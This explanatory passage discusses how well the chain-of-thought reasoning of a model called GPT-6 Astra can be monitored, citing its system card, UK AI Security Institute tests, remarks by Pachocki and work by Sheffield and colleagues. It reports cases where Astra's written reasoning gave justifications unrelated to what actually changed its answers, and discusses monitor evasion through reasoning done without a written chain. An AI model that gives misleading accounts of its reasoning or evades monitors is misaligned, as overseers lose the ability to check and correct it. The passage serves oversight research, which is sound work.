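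OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with written reasoning switched off, Astra could do a "greatly expanded" set of tasks compared with earlier models. These included tasks that required an immediate numerical answer, so the model couldn't reason in its reply or through tool use instead. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task Astra could complete without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold.

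OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning less informative than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because it was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers compared longer chains of thought. In some tests, however, a change the researchers introduced influenced Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a justification that seemed unrelated to the change. This resembles working backward from an answer, although the tests didn't examine what happened inside the model.

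OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. If that is right, a monitor can still read at least some of the model's reasoning on tasks that require it to reason in writing. According to the system card, the risk of evasion is probably limited to misbehaviour the model can complete without a chain of thought.

The cause of the improvement is uncertain. Better initial training may have contributed. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) connects it with models that are "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all", and says the company can rely less and less on reading chains of thought. Astra's reported use of recurrent depth could also have contributed. In such a design, according to Fortune (2026), part of the reasoning is not expressed in natural language.

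Pachocki has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. They consider extra depth a plausible but unproven cause of the decline in monitorability.

A model can get better at tasks without written reasoning even if its maximum depth stays the same, because it can learn to do in one pass several steps it used to write out. Success on tasks ten times longer is therefore not evidence that a model plans ten times further ahead. Astra may know more, use its existing layers better or do more work in parallel. None of these assessments tested whether it compares possible courses of action before it writes.

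The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer designs that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, other things being equal, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to report their models' depth alongside direct tests of monitorability. Developers can calculate depth before training, when they can still choose a different design.
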